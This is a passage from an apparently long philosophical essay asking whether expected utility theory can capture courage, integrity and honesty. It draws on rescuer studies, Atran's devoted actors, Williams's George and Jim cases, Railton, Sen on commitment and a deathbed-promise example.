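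Four of the six groups cared significantly more about distant people than the controls did, but the heroic rescuers did not. There were few rescuers, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also tested everyone after the event, and being a hero might change a person. Still, the results better fit the idea that rescuers put a high value on other people's lives than the idea that they like danger.

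### Absolute priority and sacred values

Perhaps no finite number is high enough. Suppose the man gives the child absolute priority, so that any chance of saving the child matters more to him than anything that could happen to himself. He ranks both of them surviving first, staying safely on the bank second and both of them drowning third. His preferences violate the continuity axiom for the same reason Ross's ranking of virtue over pleasure does. He prefers a gamble between the first and third outcomes to staying on the bank if it gives any chance of saving the child, however small, but prefers staying if it gives none.

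But he would accept near-certain death for a one-in-a-million chance of success, which is extremely rash rather than brave. So the axiom rules out a way of valuing the child that brave people don't have.

Some fighters may act with little regard for expected outcomes. The anthropologist Scott Atran, with the psychologists Jeremy Ginges, Ángel Gómez and others, has studied what they call devoted actors. These people hold some value sacred, meaning they refuse to trade it for money or other material benefits, and their identity is "fused" with a group, so that they feel inseparable from it. Atran (2017) describes them as acting from duty, in ways "dissociated from likely risks or rewards".

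The main evidence in *The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) came from 56 fighters who had faced ISIS at the village of Kudilah in northern Iraq, more than half of whom had been wounded in battle. On a tablet, each fighter dragged a circle representing himself towards either a sacred value, such as an independent Kurdistan, or a group he belonged to. The 59 per cent who chose at least one value over their own family were willing to make more sacrifices for their values than the others were. In an online study of 545 people in Spain, more than 77 per cent chose the group, usually their family, but those who chose the value were again willing to sacrifice more. The fighters' willingness to make sacrifices also depended on how strong in spirit they thought their side was compared with ISIS, but how strong they thought it was physically made no reliable difference.

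Gómez and Atran take these results as evidence against the view that combatants calculate costs and benefits, but I think the results show less than that. A fighter who puts Kurdistan above his family has a ranking, and a utility function can represent it with finite numbers. To die for a cause, he need only value it more than his life. To violate continuity, he would have to accept any loss for even the smallest chance of success, which the researchers did not test. His belief in his side's spirit might also be an estimate of its chances of winning. In one of the Spanish studies, participants thought that spiritual strength mattered more than physical strength for winning a battle.

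The study also measures devotion more than courage. The scale for the fighters counted how many extreme acts they would commit for a value, including dying and torturing women and children. A fighter who scored five out of five was therefore not necessarily braver than one who scored lower.

Other psychologists call such values "pseudo-sacred" because people will trade them, for example to save many lives. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, replies that much of the evidence comes from what American students say, whereas real fighters die and give up their families. This is a good reason to study fighters, but a man who is willing to die for his country can also be willing to compromise over it to save a million of his countrymen.

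Later studies disagree about how much sacred values affect people's willingness to fight and die for a cause. Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021), in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, asked Americans and Spaniards in six studies whether they would fight and die for their position on gun control or abortion. Fusion with the cause predicted their answers best, and sacred values predicted them less well. The devoted-actor theory predicts that the combination of the two matters most, but it had no extra effect. Atran found the extra effect in a 2025 survey of 613 Taiwanese reservists, first responders and others whom an invasion would involve directly, 49 per cent of whom counted as devoted actors. The results may differ because the Taiwanese faced a military threat. In Spain, an earlier study found the effect only after reminding people of a terrorist attack. All these surveys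 measured only what people said they would do.

### Whether brave people weigh the danger

A utility function that fits a brave man's choices may still misdescribe how he sees them. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) compares virtue to perception. A virtuous person sees one feature of a situation as the reason to act, and this reason silences the competing ones, so that they no longer count as reasons at all, rather than outweighing them. In McDowell's view, someone who has to overcome a wish to run away shows self-control, which is less than virtue. In the river sum, by contrast, the danger always counts against going in, taking 20 off the total that the child's life has to make up for.

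If silencing meant that the danger never counts, we would have to remove the 20. Going in would then be worth 103 even with a 0.05 chance of saving the child, and the man would be rash again. McDowell can avoid this by saying that the danger helps to determine whether courage calls for a rescue, and stops counting only once courage does call for one. But a man who thinks this way could make exactly the same choices as one who adds up utilities. The disagreement is then about his reasons, which the model cannot represent.

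Rescuers don't seem to calculate before they act. Rand and Epstein collected published interviews with 51 Carnegie medallists and asked 312 people to rate statements about decisions on a scale from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). The medallists' statements averaged 2.61. Ordinary people's statements averaged 2.84 when they described following their intuition and 6.23 when they described reasoning carefully. Lack of time doesn't explain the result. Another 106 people estimated how long each rescuer had to act, and the estimate was at least a minute in 36 of the 51 cases. Those rescuers sounded just as intuitive as the others.

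Aristotle thought that staying calm in a sudden alarm shows more courage than staying calm in a danger one has foreseen, because people have no time to prepare and must act from character. Decision theorists can accept this, since a person can meet the standard of expected utility without calculating anything.

The interviews are weaker evidence that rescuers gave the danger no weight. Those who died could not be interviewed, journalists chose whom to quote, and people may not remember their thoughts accurately. Some rescuers clearly noticed the risk. Kermit Kubitz, who tackled a man who was stabbing a girl in a bakery, remembered thinking that he had to get the man out of the door and that "this guy could kill me, too". He still described what he did as instinct.

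Brain scans raise a similar difficulty. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* describes an experiment in Barcelona with supporters of a radical Islamist group. When they rated their willingness to fight and die for different values, brain regions previously linked to calculating costs were less active for sacred values than for others. They might have ignored the costs, or the decision might have been easy, as it is when one option is far better than another.

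Regret is a harder problem for McDowell. Aristotle says that the better a brave man's life is, the more the prospect of death will pain him, because he knows he is losing the greatest goods. He adds that this may make him all the braver. Professional soldiers may fight better because they have little else to live for. If the man's own life no longer counts as a reason to stay on the bank, it is hard to see why losing it would pain him. Baxley uses this point against McDowell in *The price of virtue*, arguing that virtue can involve loss and that a wise person recognises this.

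A defender of silencing can retreat to the weaker claim that the brave man knows the danger is a reason to stay on the bank but isn't tempted to stay. He can then regret what he may lose without feeling torn. Haug argues in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction Between Virtue and Self-Control* that this position is unstable. Once we admit that acting virtuously can involve a loss, and that a virtuous person may justifiably feel bad about it, we have no principled reason to deny that he may feel torn as well. But then virtue starts to look like self-control. That consequence seems acceptable to me in the case of courage, because I wouldn't think less of a rescuer who admitted that part of him had wanted to stay on the bank.

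Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, offers an explanation that fits decision theory better. Moral reasons stand out to a virtuous person the way food stands out to a hungry one, because desire directs attention. A man who badly wants to save the child may simply not think about the current. This would explain many of the interviews, but it wouldn't show that McDowell is right, since a person can fail to notice a good reason.

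### Fear and the ideal maximiser

Courage seems to be partly a matter of doing what you think best although you are afraid. An ideal maximiser would not need courage, because it never has any difficulty doing what it thinks best. Park and Park observe that real people, unlike the economist's rational agent, sometimes lack the strength of will to do what is in their own interest.

Suppose that going into the water would terrify the man, and that he subtracts 12 from the utility of going in to account for the terror. With the child valued at 60 and the original odds, going in is now worth 98 instead of 110, so he should stay on the bank. This describes someone who decides that the rescue isn't worth the terror, but not someone who decides that he ought to go in and then can't make himself do it. The second man has failed by his own standard, and he is the one who needed courage in the sense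 of mastering fear.

A decision theorist can reply that expected utility is a standard, which needn't cover everything people need to meet it, just as the rules of arithmetic don't cover concentration. I find this convincing as a defence of the theory. But it means accepting that courage belongs to the psychology of agents who fall short of the ideal, so a description of the ideal agent will leave it out.

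It is less clear how much of courage consists in mastering fear. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* discusses Frost, one of the men who confronted the attacker near London Bridge in 2019. While growing up in South Africa, he had taught himself to "override" his "fear factor" when someone else was in danger. The Carnegie medallists rarely describe anything like this. Rand and Epstein found words to do with inhibition in only 13.5 per cent of the medallists' statements, compared with 40 per cent of the statements about careful reasoning. Counting words is a crude method, and a man who overcame his fear years ago may no longer have any to mention. But Rhoads and colleagues also found that heroic rescuers report less distress about themselves in emergencies than other people do, so some brave people may have less fear to overcome.

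Aristotle would not want brave people to feel no fear. Fear is useful because it draws attention to danger, and a person who can't feel it may misjudge the odds. According to the book review *Gopal Sreenivasan, Emotion and Virtue Five Questions About Courage* (2023), the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan similarly thinks that a virtuous person needs the right emotional dispositions partly for cognitive reasons. Courage is a good test of this view because fear is clearly the relevant emotion. The river calculation starts with a 0.2 chance of drowning. A man on the bank has to estimate that chance, and if Sreenivasan is right, being properly afraid of the river helps him do so.

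### The letter-writers

In the river example there was at least a child to save. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot discusses people who had no such prospect, prisoners whom the Nazis had condemned to death and whose last letters survive. One, a farm boy from the Sudetenland, had refused to join the SS. He told his parents that he would rather die than have the horrors of the SS on his conscience. His refusal could not be expected to shorten the war or save anybody in particular.

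If we count only his own survival and the lives he might save, joining is worth 100 to the man and refusing is worth 0. To represent his choice to refuse, a theorist therefore has to count the refusal itself as part of the outcome. The man then ranks dying without having served above living after having served, and a finite utility function can represent this ranking too.

Foot mainly argued against the desire-based account of reasons, which holds that people have a reason to do something only if it serves some desire of theirs. This account implies that the boy had a reason to refuse because he cared about not taking part in murder. It also implies that another boy who didn't care and joined happily would have had no reason to refuse, but Foot thinks that he would.

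Foot had once held a view much closer to the one she was attacking. In the 1970s she argued that morality gives reasons only to people who care about the ends it serves. McDowell objected that moral reasons do not depend on what the agent desires, as Bakhurst explains in *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022). Foot agreed by the time she wrote *Natural Goodness*.

Defenders of desire-based accounts can say that the second boy is callous and cruel without saying that he has ignored a reason. Foot replied with a question she took from the philosopher Warren Quinn: why would practical rationality matter so much if it only served whatever desires a person had, however shameful? We also call people foolish when they ruin their health for something trivial, even if they don't care about their health at the time. If prudence can give them a reason that their present desires don't, it is unclear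 why justice can't. A committed defender could deny that prudence gives them such a reason, and then the argument reaches a stalemate.

Expected utility theory can represent the choices of the boy who refused and the boy who joined equally well, without implying that either was right. This limits its use in explaining courage. It can represent the first boy's preference for death, but it can't explain why he was right to have that preference.

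Foot also asked whether the letter-writers had sacrificed their happiness. She thought that in one sense they plainly had, since they loved their families and wanted to live, but that in another sense they had not, because they would not have counted life after giving in as happy.

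## Integrity and acting on commitments against one's own goals

The farm boy who refused to join the SS showed integrity as well as courage, since he held to what he stood for when abandoning it would have saved his life. But people can stand for almost anything. Suppose another boy from the same village joined the SS because he sincerely believed in its cause, never hid his views, turned down a safe posting that would have compromised them, and died for them. If this volunteer had integrity too, then integrity doesn't depend on having good values, and a model of rational choice has a better chance of capturing it.

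### Consistency, identity and standing for something

On the simplest account, integrity is a kind of consistency among a person's desires. Harry Frankfurt developed the most influential version, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* points out, he didn't offer it as a definition of integrity. People have desires about which of their desires to act on. A student may want both to go to a party and to study, but want to act on her desire to study. If she sides with studying without reservation, so that no conflict remains at any level, Frankfurt calls her wholehearted.

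Decision theorists might like this account because the axioms of expected utility theory are also conditions of consistency. Those axioms, however, apply to a person's ranking of options, not to her desires about her desires. But the volunteer easily meets the account's standard for integrity, because he has no inner conflict. So does a used-car dealer who lies to all his customers and wholeheartedly wants to sell cars for as much as he can get. The philosopher Lynne McFall thought nobody could say with a straight face that "Harold demonstrates great integrity in his single-minded pursuit of approval."

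The account also excludes some people who have integrity. A woman with a demanding job and a sick father may feel torn as long as she cares about both. Cheshire Calhoun argues that people in such a situation can lose their integrity by becoming wholehearted.

Christine Korsgaard tries to derive moral content from consistency over time. She borrows Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his fortune to the needy but expects to become less generous with age. He asks his wife to promise that the money will go even if he later protests. Korsgaard thinks he is treating his future self as a stranger. She argues that to be a single agent over time, he has to act on principles he could still endorse later, and that only moral principles meet this condition. If she were right, the volunteer would fail as an agent, and some of morality would follow from what it takes to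 act at all. David Enoch replies that a person could do without such demanding agency and settle for something similar, which he calls "shmagency", that lets him get things done without universal principles. The nobleman seems able to do this by relying on his wife's promise.

On a second account, integrity means loyalty to the commitments that make people who they are. Bernard Williams held this view. He thought that some projects matter so much to a person that without them it would be unclear why he should go on living. This account explains why giving up a cause can damage someone's integrity when giving up a favourite restaurant can't. But the volunteer has integrity on this account too. Williams could accept this, because he didn't think integrity was a virtue. Benevolence moves people to help others, and courage enables them to act well in spite of danger, but in his view integrity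 provides no motive of its own. A harder problem is that people also show integrity in matters that aren't central to their lives. The accountant showed integrity when she reported the fraud, even if her life is about her children and her garden.

Calhoun thinks that integrity is mainly social. People with integrity stand for something before others who are also trying to work out what is worth doing, and they treat their own best judgement as something that should matter to those others. So they don't conceal it to avoid a penalty or recant it for a reward. This fits the accountant well, since she would have concealed her judgement by keeping quiet. It also gives a reason to deny that the volunteer has integrity, because he stands up for his own judgement without proper respect for anybody else's.

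Calhoun's account depends heavily on what counts as "proper respect." People we admire for their integrity often refuse to budge when everyone around them says they are wrong, and so do fanatics. Calhoun doesn't make clear how to tell the two apart.

Other philosophers restrict what a person of integrity can believe. Elizabeth Ashford requires a sure grasp of one's real moral obligations, so we could credit people with integrity only if we thought they were right. This is too strict, because we often say that an opponent has integrity to show respect despite disagreeing. Mark Halfon requires only moral purpose and careful thinking, and admits that a Nazi could in principle have both. A compromise is to require that a person's moral outlook be intelligible and defensible, even if mistaken. Someone who rejects the Pope's views on women in the Church can then still call him a man of integrity,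 but nobody has to say the same of the volunteer. This seems about right, but it requires a judgement about which outlooks are defensible, which expected utility theory can't provide.

### George, Jim and Williams's argument

Williams's best-known use of integrity is an attack on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. He made this attack through two stories in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973).

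George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist tells him that if he refuses, the post will go to someone who will pursue the research with much more zeal.

Jim is on a botanical expedition when he walks into the square of a small South American town. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, picked at random, as a warning to protesters. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

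According to Williams, a utilitarian must say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and must find both answers obvious. His argument against this way of thinking can be set out in six steps.

1. For a utilitarian, value belongs ultimately to states of affairs. It makes no difference in itself whether Jim brings a death about or Pedro does.
2. People are therefore as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams calls this negative responsibility.
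3. What Jim ought to do then depends on everybody's projects, including Pedro's murderous ones. Jim's own projects enter the sum as one set of satisfactions among many.
4. Some projects are commitments, with which a person identifies so deeply that they are what his life is about. George's opposition to these weapons may be one.
5. Nobody can treat such a commitment as a dispensable satisfaction, to be dropped whenever other people's projects change the total, and still act from his own convictions.
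6. Utilitarianism demands that people treat their commitments in this way. It therefore alienates them from their own actions, which is literally "an attack on" their integrity.

Williams argues that a utilitarian can't answer the fifth step by adding George's distress to the sum. In Jim's case, one man's distress would count for very little against nineteen lives. The distress is also irrational by utilitarian standards, because if taking the job is right, George has no reason to feel bad about it. A utilitarian who counts irrational feelings anyway must also count the discomfort that a bigoted majority feels at the sight of a harmless minority, and might end up recommending the minority's removal. Jim's horror at the idea of killing is also part of how he judges that killing is wrong, so he disregards that judgement if he treats the horror as an unpleasant experience with a certain weight.

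Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong for George but probably right for Jim, so he did not think integrity always outweighs other considerations. He objects that the utilitarian reaches the answer in Jim's case without taking seriously the difference between killing someone and letting Pedro do it. He doesn't say why this difference should decide George's case and not Jim's, although he suggests asking how far an objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed.

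Many critics answer that utilitarians can have integrity too. If George were a convinced utilitarian, promoting well-being would be his deepest commitment, and he would be true to it by taking the job. Williams partly responds to this in the same essay by arguing that the project of satisfying people's projects would be empty if nobody had any others. But this shows only that not everyone could be a utilitarian and nothing else. George could be, as long as the people around him had other projects. So the critics are right that utilitarianism needn't destroy a utilitarian's integrity. But it still requires everyone else to give up theirs, and some utilitarians accept this because they think morality is very demanding in a world with so much preventable suffering.

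### Whether the argument applies to expected utility theory

The first three steps depend on impartiality, and expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to be impartial. Suppose that Jim minds a villager's death equally whoever causes it, but that killing someone himself is worse for him by a further amount $k$, measured in deaths. Let $q$ be the chance that the captain keeps his word, and suppose that if he breaks it the other nineteen die as well. Then

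$$EU(\text{shoot})=-1-k-19(1-q)$$

$$EU(\text{refuse})=-20$$

and Jim should shoot only if $k$ is less than $19q$. If he trusts the captain completely, he should refuse if $k$ is above 19. If he thinks the captain is as likely to lie as not, he should refuse if it is above 9.5. The utilitarian in Williams's argument insists that $k$ is zero. Expected utility theory accepts any value, and it would equally allow George to rank weapons research below unemployment. Their commitments then help to determine the ranking, instead of competing with the satisfactions of strangers.

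One might object that this only sets how many lives must be at stake before Jim gives up his commitment. If $k$ is 50, he will refuse to shoot one villager to save nineteen but will shoot one to save a hundred. But Williams can't consistently make this objection, since he thought Jim should probably shoot to save nineteen. He could object to Jim's looking up the value of $k$ before deciding, but Jim can meet the standard of expected utility without using it to decide.

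Williams made a related complaint in a later essay, *Persons, Character and Morality*. A man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If he thinks that she is his wife and that in such cases it is permissible to save one's wife, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would think only of her. *The Alienation Objection* describes how critics turn this phrase against utilitarianism, which seems to subordinate every other concern to a single desire for the greater good. Thinking that saving his wife maximised his expected utility would be just as bad, but the man doesn't need to think this, because his utilities only represent his preference that she live.

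A more serious problem arises if a theorist describes George as valuing his own integrity and adds a term for it to his utility function. Williams pointed out that if integrity came with a characteristic thought, the thought could only be about oneself. A George who refuses the job to keep his integrity is thinking about himself, whereas the George we admire is thinking about nerve gas. Both rank refusing above accepting, so a theorist can't tell them apart by their choice, and one who picks the wrong term misdescribes George's motive.

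### Railton's conditional commitments

Utilitarians can also use the distinction between a standard and a guide. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Peter Railton (1984) agrees that something is wrong with people who filter all their affections through morality. His example is John, a model husband. When a friend praises his devotion to his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else. Anne might reasonably be hurt by this explanation.

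Railton contrasts John with Juan, who says of his wife, "I love Linda. I even like her." Juan also believes that morality is about doing good. If his friend presses him, he will say that the world is better for having marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if they were always asking who needed them most. But he doesn't look after Linda for that reason. Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan acts for the sake of his wife, friends and causes, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life did less good than it could.

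This may sound psychologically impossible. Railton compares it to a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional advises him to concentrate on the game itself. He learns to love it, and he wins more often. He would have dropped this approach if his results had got worse, but on court he no longer thinks constantly about the score. His love of the game is genuine even though he developed it in order to win more.

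Juan's character will sometimes lead him to do less good than he could. He may pay for an extra trip to see Linda when she is unhappy, although the money would have paid for a well in a village that needed one. Railton accepts that the trip may be the wrong act by the consequentialist standard, even if Juan has the character he ought to have. A man who could always send the money instead would be a different sort of husband, and might do less good over his life.

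Williams had anticipated part of this defence. He compared a utilitarian's rules of thumb to a company's policy of paying small bills without checking them. The policy makes sense because checking costs more than the occasional mistake, but that is no reason to pay a bill once someone has found a mistake in it. The older chemist has already told George that refusing will do harm, so George can't use a rule of thumb to avoid the calculation. Railton can answer that people can't suspend a commitment for one occasion and then resume it, as they can with a rule of thumb, so they can't have the good it does without the harm.

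Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the problem lies in the conditions that govern the relationship as well as in the agent's motives. Juan never thinks about the greater good when he is with Linda, but he would end their marriage if it stopped serving the greater good. If Linda found this out, she might feel much as Anne did.

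Railton argues that almost all real commitments have conditions, and that "contingency is not expendability". Most people would leave a spouse who became cruel, and their love is no less real for that. But it matters what the condition is, as Railton admits in a footnote. A spouse's cruelty is a fact about the marriage, whereas Linda's marriage depends on whether Juan could do more good elsewhere, which may have nothing to do with her. Still, few people would want a husband who would stay even if a thousand people would die as a result. Cocking and Oakley's objection is therefore strong if Juan would leave for a slightly better total, but weak if he would leave only to prevent a disaster. A strict consequentialist has to set the threshold for leaving low, although the damage done by leaving raises it somewhat.

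Expected utility theory doesn't set the threshold, so Linda's husband can rank their marriage above any ordinary gain to strangers. The theory describes people with integrity better than utilitarianism does because it doesn't specify what anyone should care about. But anyone who wants to justify integrity has to add something to the theory, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano does when he defends integrity to consequentialists by pointing to its effects.

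### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* challenges the economists' model more directly. Sen uses "commitment" to mean acting for a reason that is independent of one's own welfare, whereas Williams uses it to mean a project that someone identifies with.

Sen contrasts commitment with sympathy. In a passage that *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes, a person learns that others are being tortured. If the knowledge makes her sick, her concern is sympathy. If it doesn't make her feel worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her concern is commitment. Acting from sympathy may also help her, since knowing about the torture makes her ill. Economists can include sympathy in a theory of self-interest by letting one person's welfare depend on another's. They can't do the same with commitment, which "drives a wedge between personal choice and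 personal welfare".

Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is upset when the second takes the large one. The first boy says he would have taken the small one himself. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's enjoyment pleased him, he has lost nothing. But his anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought it was the decent thing to do.

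Commitment doesn't always require self-sacrifice. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* explains that Sen first defines it as choosing an act that one expects to be worse for oneself than some available alternative, then widens the definition to cover cases in which duty happens to coincide with self-interest. An accountant who reports fraud and takes the regulator's reward still acts from commitment if she would have reported it without the reward, so one can't identify commitment from a single choice. Sen thinks observing choices isn't enough in general, and that economists would also have to use introspection and discussion.

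Sen's "rational fool" has only one ranking of preferences, which is supposed to show what she chooses, what she wants and what is good for her. John Harsanyi had already given people two rankings, one for their personal preferences and one for their ethical ones, but this doesn't settle what they do when the two conflict. Sen proposes that people also rank their rankings. Someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" would rather have a ranking that puts lentils above lamb than the one she has. She may order the lentils for that reason, though she would enjoy the lamb more.

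Daniel Hausman replies by defining a preference more broadly, as a ranking of options all things considered, including duty as well as pleasure. If the woman orders the lentils, she prefers, all things considered, to have lentils. The accountant likewise prefers to report. Neither preference implies anything about the person's welfare, so the wedge remains, but it now separates preference from welfare instead of choice from preference. This is the minimal reading of utility, and it answers everything in Sen's argument so far. Sen's rankings of rankings are still useful for describing people who wish they were different, since a single utility function over meals doesn't represent the woman's regret that she likes lamb. But the case against the model now applies only to economists who measure utility by personal welfare.

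### Whether people can act on goals that are not their own

Sen later made a stronger claim in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005). He credits Gary Becker and other economists with broadening the idea of self-interest, but argues that a person can have good reason to follow rules that go beyond her own goals, even when those goals already include the good of others. Living among other people gives her reasons to take their goals into account. He therefore rejects what he calls self-goal choice, the assumption that everything a person chooses serves her own goals.

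*Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid 2007) collects responses from philosophers and economists, with a reply by Sen. One contributor, Philip Pettit, distinguishes between commitment that might modify a person's goals and commitment that might displace them. If the accountant learns how much the health fund matters to its patients and comes to want it protected, her goals have been modified, and her utility function can include protecting the fund. If commitment displaces her goals, she acts on a goal that isn't hers and doesn't become hers. The minimal reading cannot accommodate the second case if a utility function is meant to represent what the agent herself prefers.

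Pettit doubts that anyone can act on a commitment that displaces their own goals. To act intentionally is to pursue some goal in light of one's beliefs. We explain why a woman is walking to the station by saying that she wants to catch a train and believes that trains leave from there. If she had no goals, we couldn't explain why she was walking. So if she helps a friend move house, helping him has become one of her goals, even if she would never have thought of it herself. Ann Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, presents the problem as a dilemma. If the motive comes from outside the agent, the action isn't really her own, but if it comes from inside, her goals haven't been displaced. Cudd tries to escape the dilemma by widening the theory of agency to include commitments that people hold tacitly.

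Sen answers that we can let other people's goals guide us without adopting them. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines you are sitting by the window on a plane, enjoying the sun. The man beside you asks you to lower the shade so he can see his screen and play a computer game. You think the game is silly and a waste of his time, but you lower the shade. You do so because you don't think it is your place to stop him, not because you want him to play.

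Pettit can say that your goal was to be considerate, or to keep out of his way. Whether this is a good reply depends on what we mean by a goal. If a goal is whatever someone is trying to do, you had one, since you were trying to lower the shade. But then the claim that people always act on their own goals is true by definition, like the claim that everyone who chooses consistently is pursuing her own interests. We usually mean a result that a person would also try to bring about in other ways. If your goal was for your neighbour to play his game, you would also lend him your charger when his battery ran out. If your goal was to be considerate, you might look around the cabin for other people to oblige. Someone who lowers the shade and goes back to her book seems to be following a rule about how to treat people.

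Groups provide another kind of case, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners who each care only about their own sentence both confess, and each serves five years. If they both act as if they wanted the smallest total sentence, they both stay silent, and each serves one year. They achieve their own goals better by following a rule that isn't based on those goals. In *Conclusion*, Peacock notes that Sen's later account of choosing against one's own goals closely resembles this idea of acting on an "as-if" ranking.

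The prisoners stay silent as if they wanted to minimize their total years in prison, but the utility function that fits this behavior doesn't represent what they want. A theorist could find this out by offering them a different choice. A prisoner who cared about the total would serve an extra year to spare his partner two, but one who was only doing his part in a joint plan might refuse. The theorist could then write a more complicated function for him, in which doing his part has a value of its own. Pettit would say that doing his part was the prisoner's goal all along.

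A determined theorist could probably accommodate any choice in this way, so Sen hasn't shown that committed people can't be represented. But he has given a good reason to doubt that the function always represents their goals. Suppose the accountant could expose ten frauds by forging one invoice. If her goal is to reduce fraud, she should forge it. If she won't, the theorist can count the forgery as part of the outcome and give it a large negative value. The resulting function may fit all her choices. But if she isn't trying to minimise anything, and forging invoices is just something she doesn't do, we can use the function to predict what she will choose but not to explain why.

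## Honesty and motives that look to the past

The accountant won't forge an invoice, even to expose ten frauds. A forged invoice is a written lie, and refusing to lie is the easiest part of honesty to state. But people can be thoroughly dishonest without saying or writing anything false.

### Lying, misleading and making the truth understood

Suppose an auditor from the health fund visits the company before anyone has reported the fraud, and asks a clerk whether the company delivers everything it bills for. The company did in March but not in April. If the clerk says "Always", he is lying. If he says "I checked the March deliveries myself, and every item arrived", he is telling the truth, but he leaves the auditor with the same false belief. If he says he would rather not answer, he neither lies nor misleads her, though she learns little. A clerk who wants her to understand will tell her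 that March was fine and that she should look at April.

*Notes on Honesty*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, calls the rule against saying anything literally false the "wizard's oath" and treats it as an imitation of honesty. The clerk who talks only about March keeps this oath. The essay contrasts it with "deep honesty", which means explaining what you actually believe instead of managing the other person's reactions. Saying something false can even help people understand the truth. Physics teachers, for example, give beginners simplified laws that they know to be wrong, because the full account would confuse them.

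A clerk who mentions April only to get his manager's job, or to protect his reputation, is truthful but not necessarily honest.

A decision theorist can describe the candid clerk fairly easily, since the clerk wants a particular result, the auditor's understanding. Refusing to lie is harder to describe this way. Suppose the auditor distrusts the clerk so much that she believes the opposite of whatever he says. He could then get her to believe the truth by lying. If he still won't lie, he can't be aiming only at her understanding.

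### Gratitude and other backward-looking motives

Teichmann (2018), in *Rational Choice Theory and Backward-Looking Motives*, argues that decision theory misdescribes gratitude, fidelity and many forms of honesty because it places every reason in the future. On the model he attacks, a person does something either as an end in itself or as a means to some achievable state of affairs. In his example, from the 2022 version, you send flowers to Emily and, when asked why, reply, "Because she drove me to hospital when I broke my arm." This reason is a fact about the past, which you cannot now bring about.

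A defender of the model will say that your real reason was something the flowers would achieve, such as Emily's pleasure. But suppose you learn that you were confused by pain that day and that Emily's sister drove you. Flowers would please Emily as much as before, but you no longer have your original reason to send them to her. The defender might answer that people enjoy a gift more when they have earned it. *The Importance of the Past* (2013), the paper on which Teichmann based the later chapter, describes someone who reasons this way, calculating that flowers will give more pleasure after a favour. Someone can know how to please people in this way without being grateful to them.

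Honesty, like gratitude, is often a response to something in the past. If the auditor asks the candid clerk why he wrote that no wheelchairs arrived in April, the clerk can say, "Because none did." The philosopher Anselm Müller, whom Teichmann cites, extends the idea beyond the past by contrasting a response to a fact that seems to call for one with attraction to something good that one could bring about. On this view, an honest answer about what is in the warehouse today is like a thank-you note because both respond to a fact.

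Teichmann also thinks the model does harm by encouraging people to see themselves as living in the present, only loosely connected to their past and future selves, so that their commitments become fluid. He does not measure this influence, and it would be hard to measure.

His argument works well against the view that every reason for acting is a goal to be reached. Expected utility theory on the minimal reading doesn't imply that, since it leaves open what people's reasons are. The past still creates a technical problem for the theory. All the options open to someone at a given moment share the same past. If outcomes include only what happens from now on, then two people with the same possible futures and the same utility function must choose alike, whatever either of them has promised.

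### The deathbed promise

A dying woman gives her nephew £10,000 in cash and asks him to spend it on repairing the organ in a village chapel. He promises. She dies that night, and nobody else knows about the money or the promise. Hardly anyone goes to the chapel, and a nearby hospice could do much more good with £10,000. The nephew agrees, and would assign a utility of 20 to repairing the organ and 50 to helping the hospice. He pays for the organ anyway because he promised.

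Suppose a second man with the same values finds £10,000 in an old coat of his own and gives it to the hospice. The two men chose differently between the same two futures, and neither seems confused.

It is hard to find a future result that explains the nephew's choice. His aunt can't be disappointed, and nobody will trust him less. He might feel guilty if he broke his word, but suppose he could take a pill that made him forget the promise, and then give the money to the hospice with a clear conscience. If he only wanted to avoid guilt, he should take the pill, but it wouldn't help him keep his promise.

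*Notes on Honesty* discusses a book on lying by the philosopher Sissela Bok, who warned that people who justify a lie tend to overlook what it does to their own character. Breaking a secret promise could likewise make the next one easier to break. That harm is real, but if the nephew were dying too and had to post the cheque that afternoon, it would disappear, and he could still think that he owed it to his aunt.

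*What We Owe the Past*, another forum essay, suggests that commitments to dead people matter because they represent what those people cared about. On this view, the nephew may be aiming at a future result, a repaired organ that his aunt would have wanted. But she may have wanted many things that she never asked him to do, and her wishes alone would not make him feel bound in the way his promise does.

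*The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman 2020) places that addition in the promise itself. Most theories explain the duty to keep a promise by some external feature. Liberman argues that promising to do something expresses a resolution to do it, and that resolving commits you to it, other things being equal. This suits the deathbed case, where the usual external features are missing. One difficulty is that the nephew can't release himself from a promise to his aunt just by changing his mind, as he could with a resolution to learn Italian.

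A utilitarian can still say that the nephew made a sentimental mistake by repairing the organ and that the hospice should have had the money. But even if he was wrong, "I promised" describes his motive better than any result he might have hoped for.

### Counting a kept promise as part of the outcome

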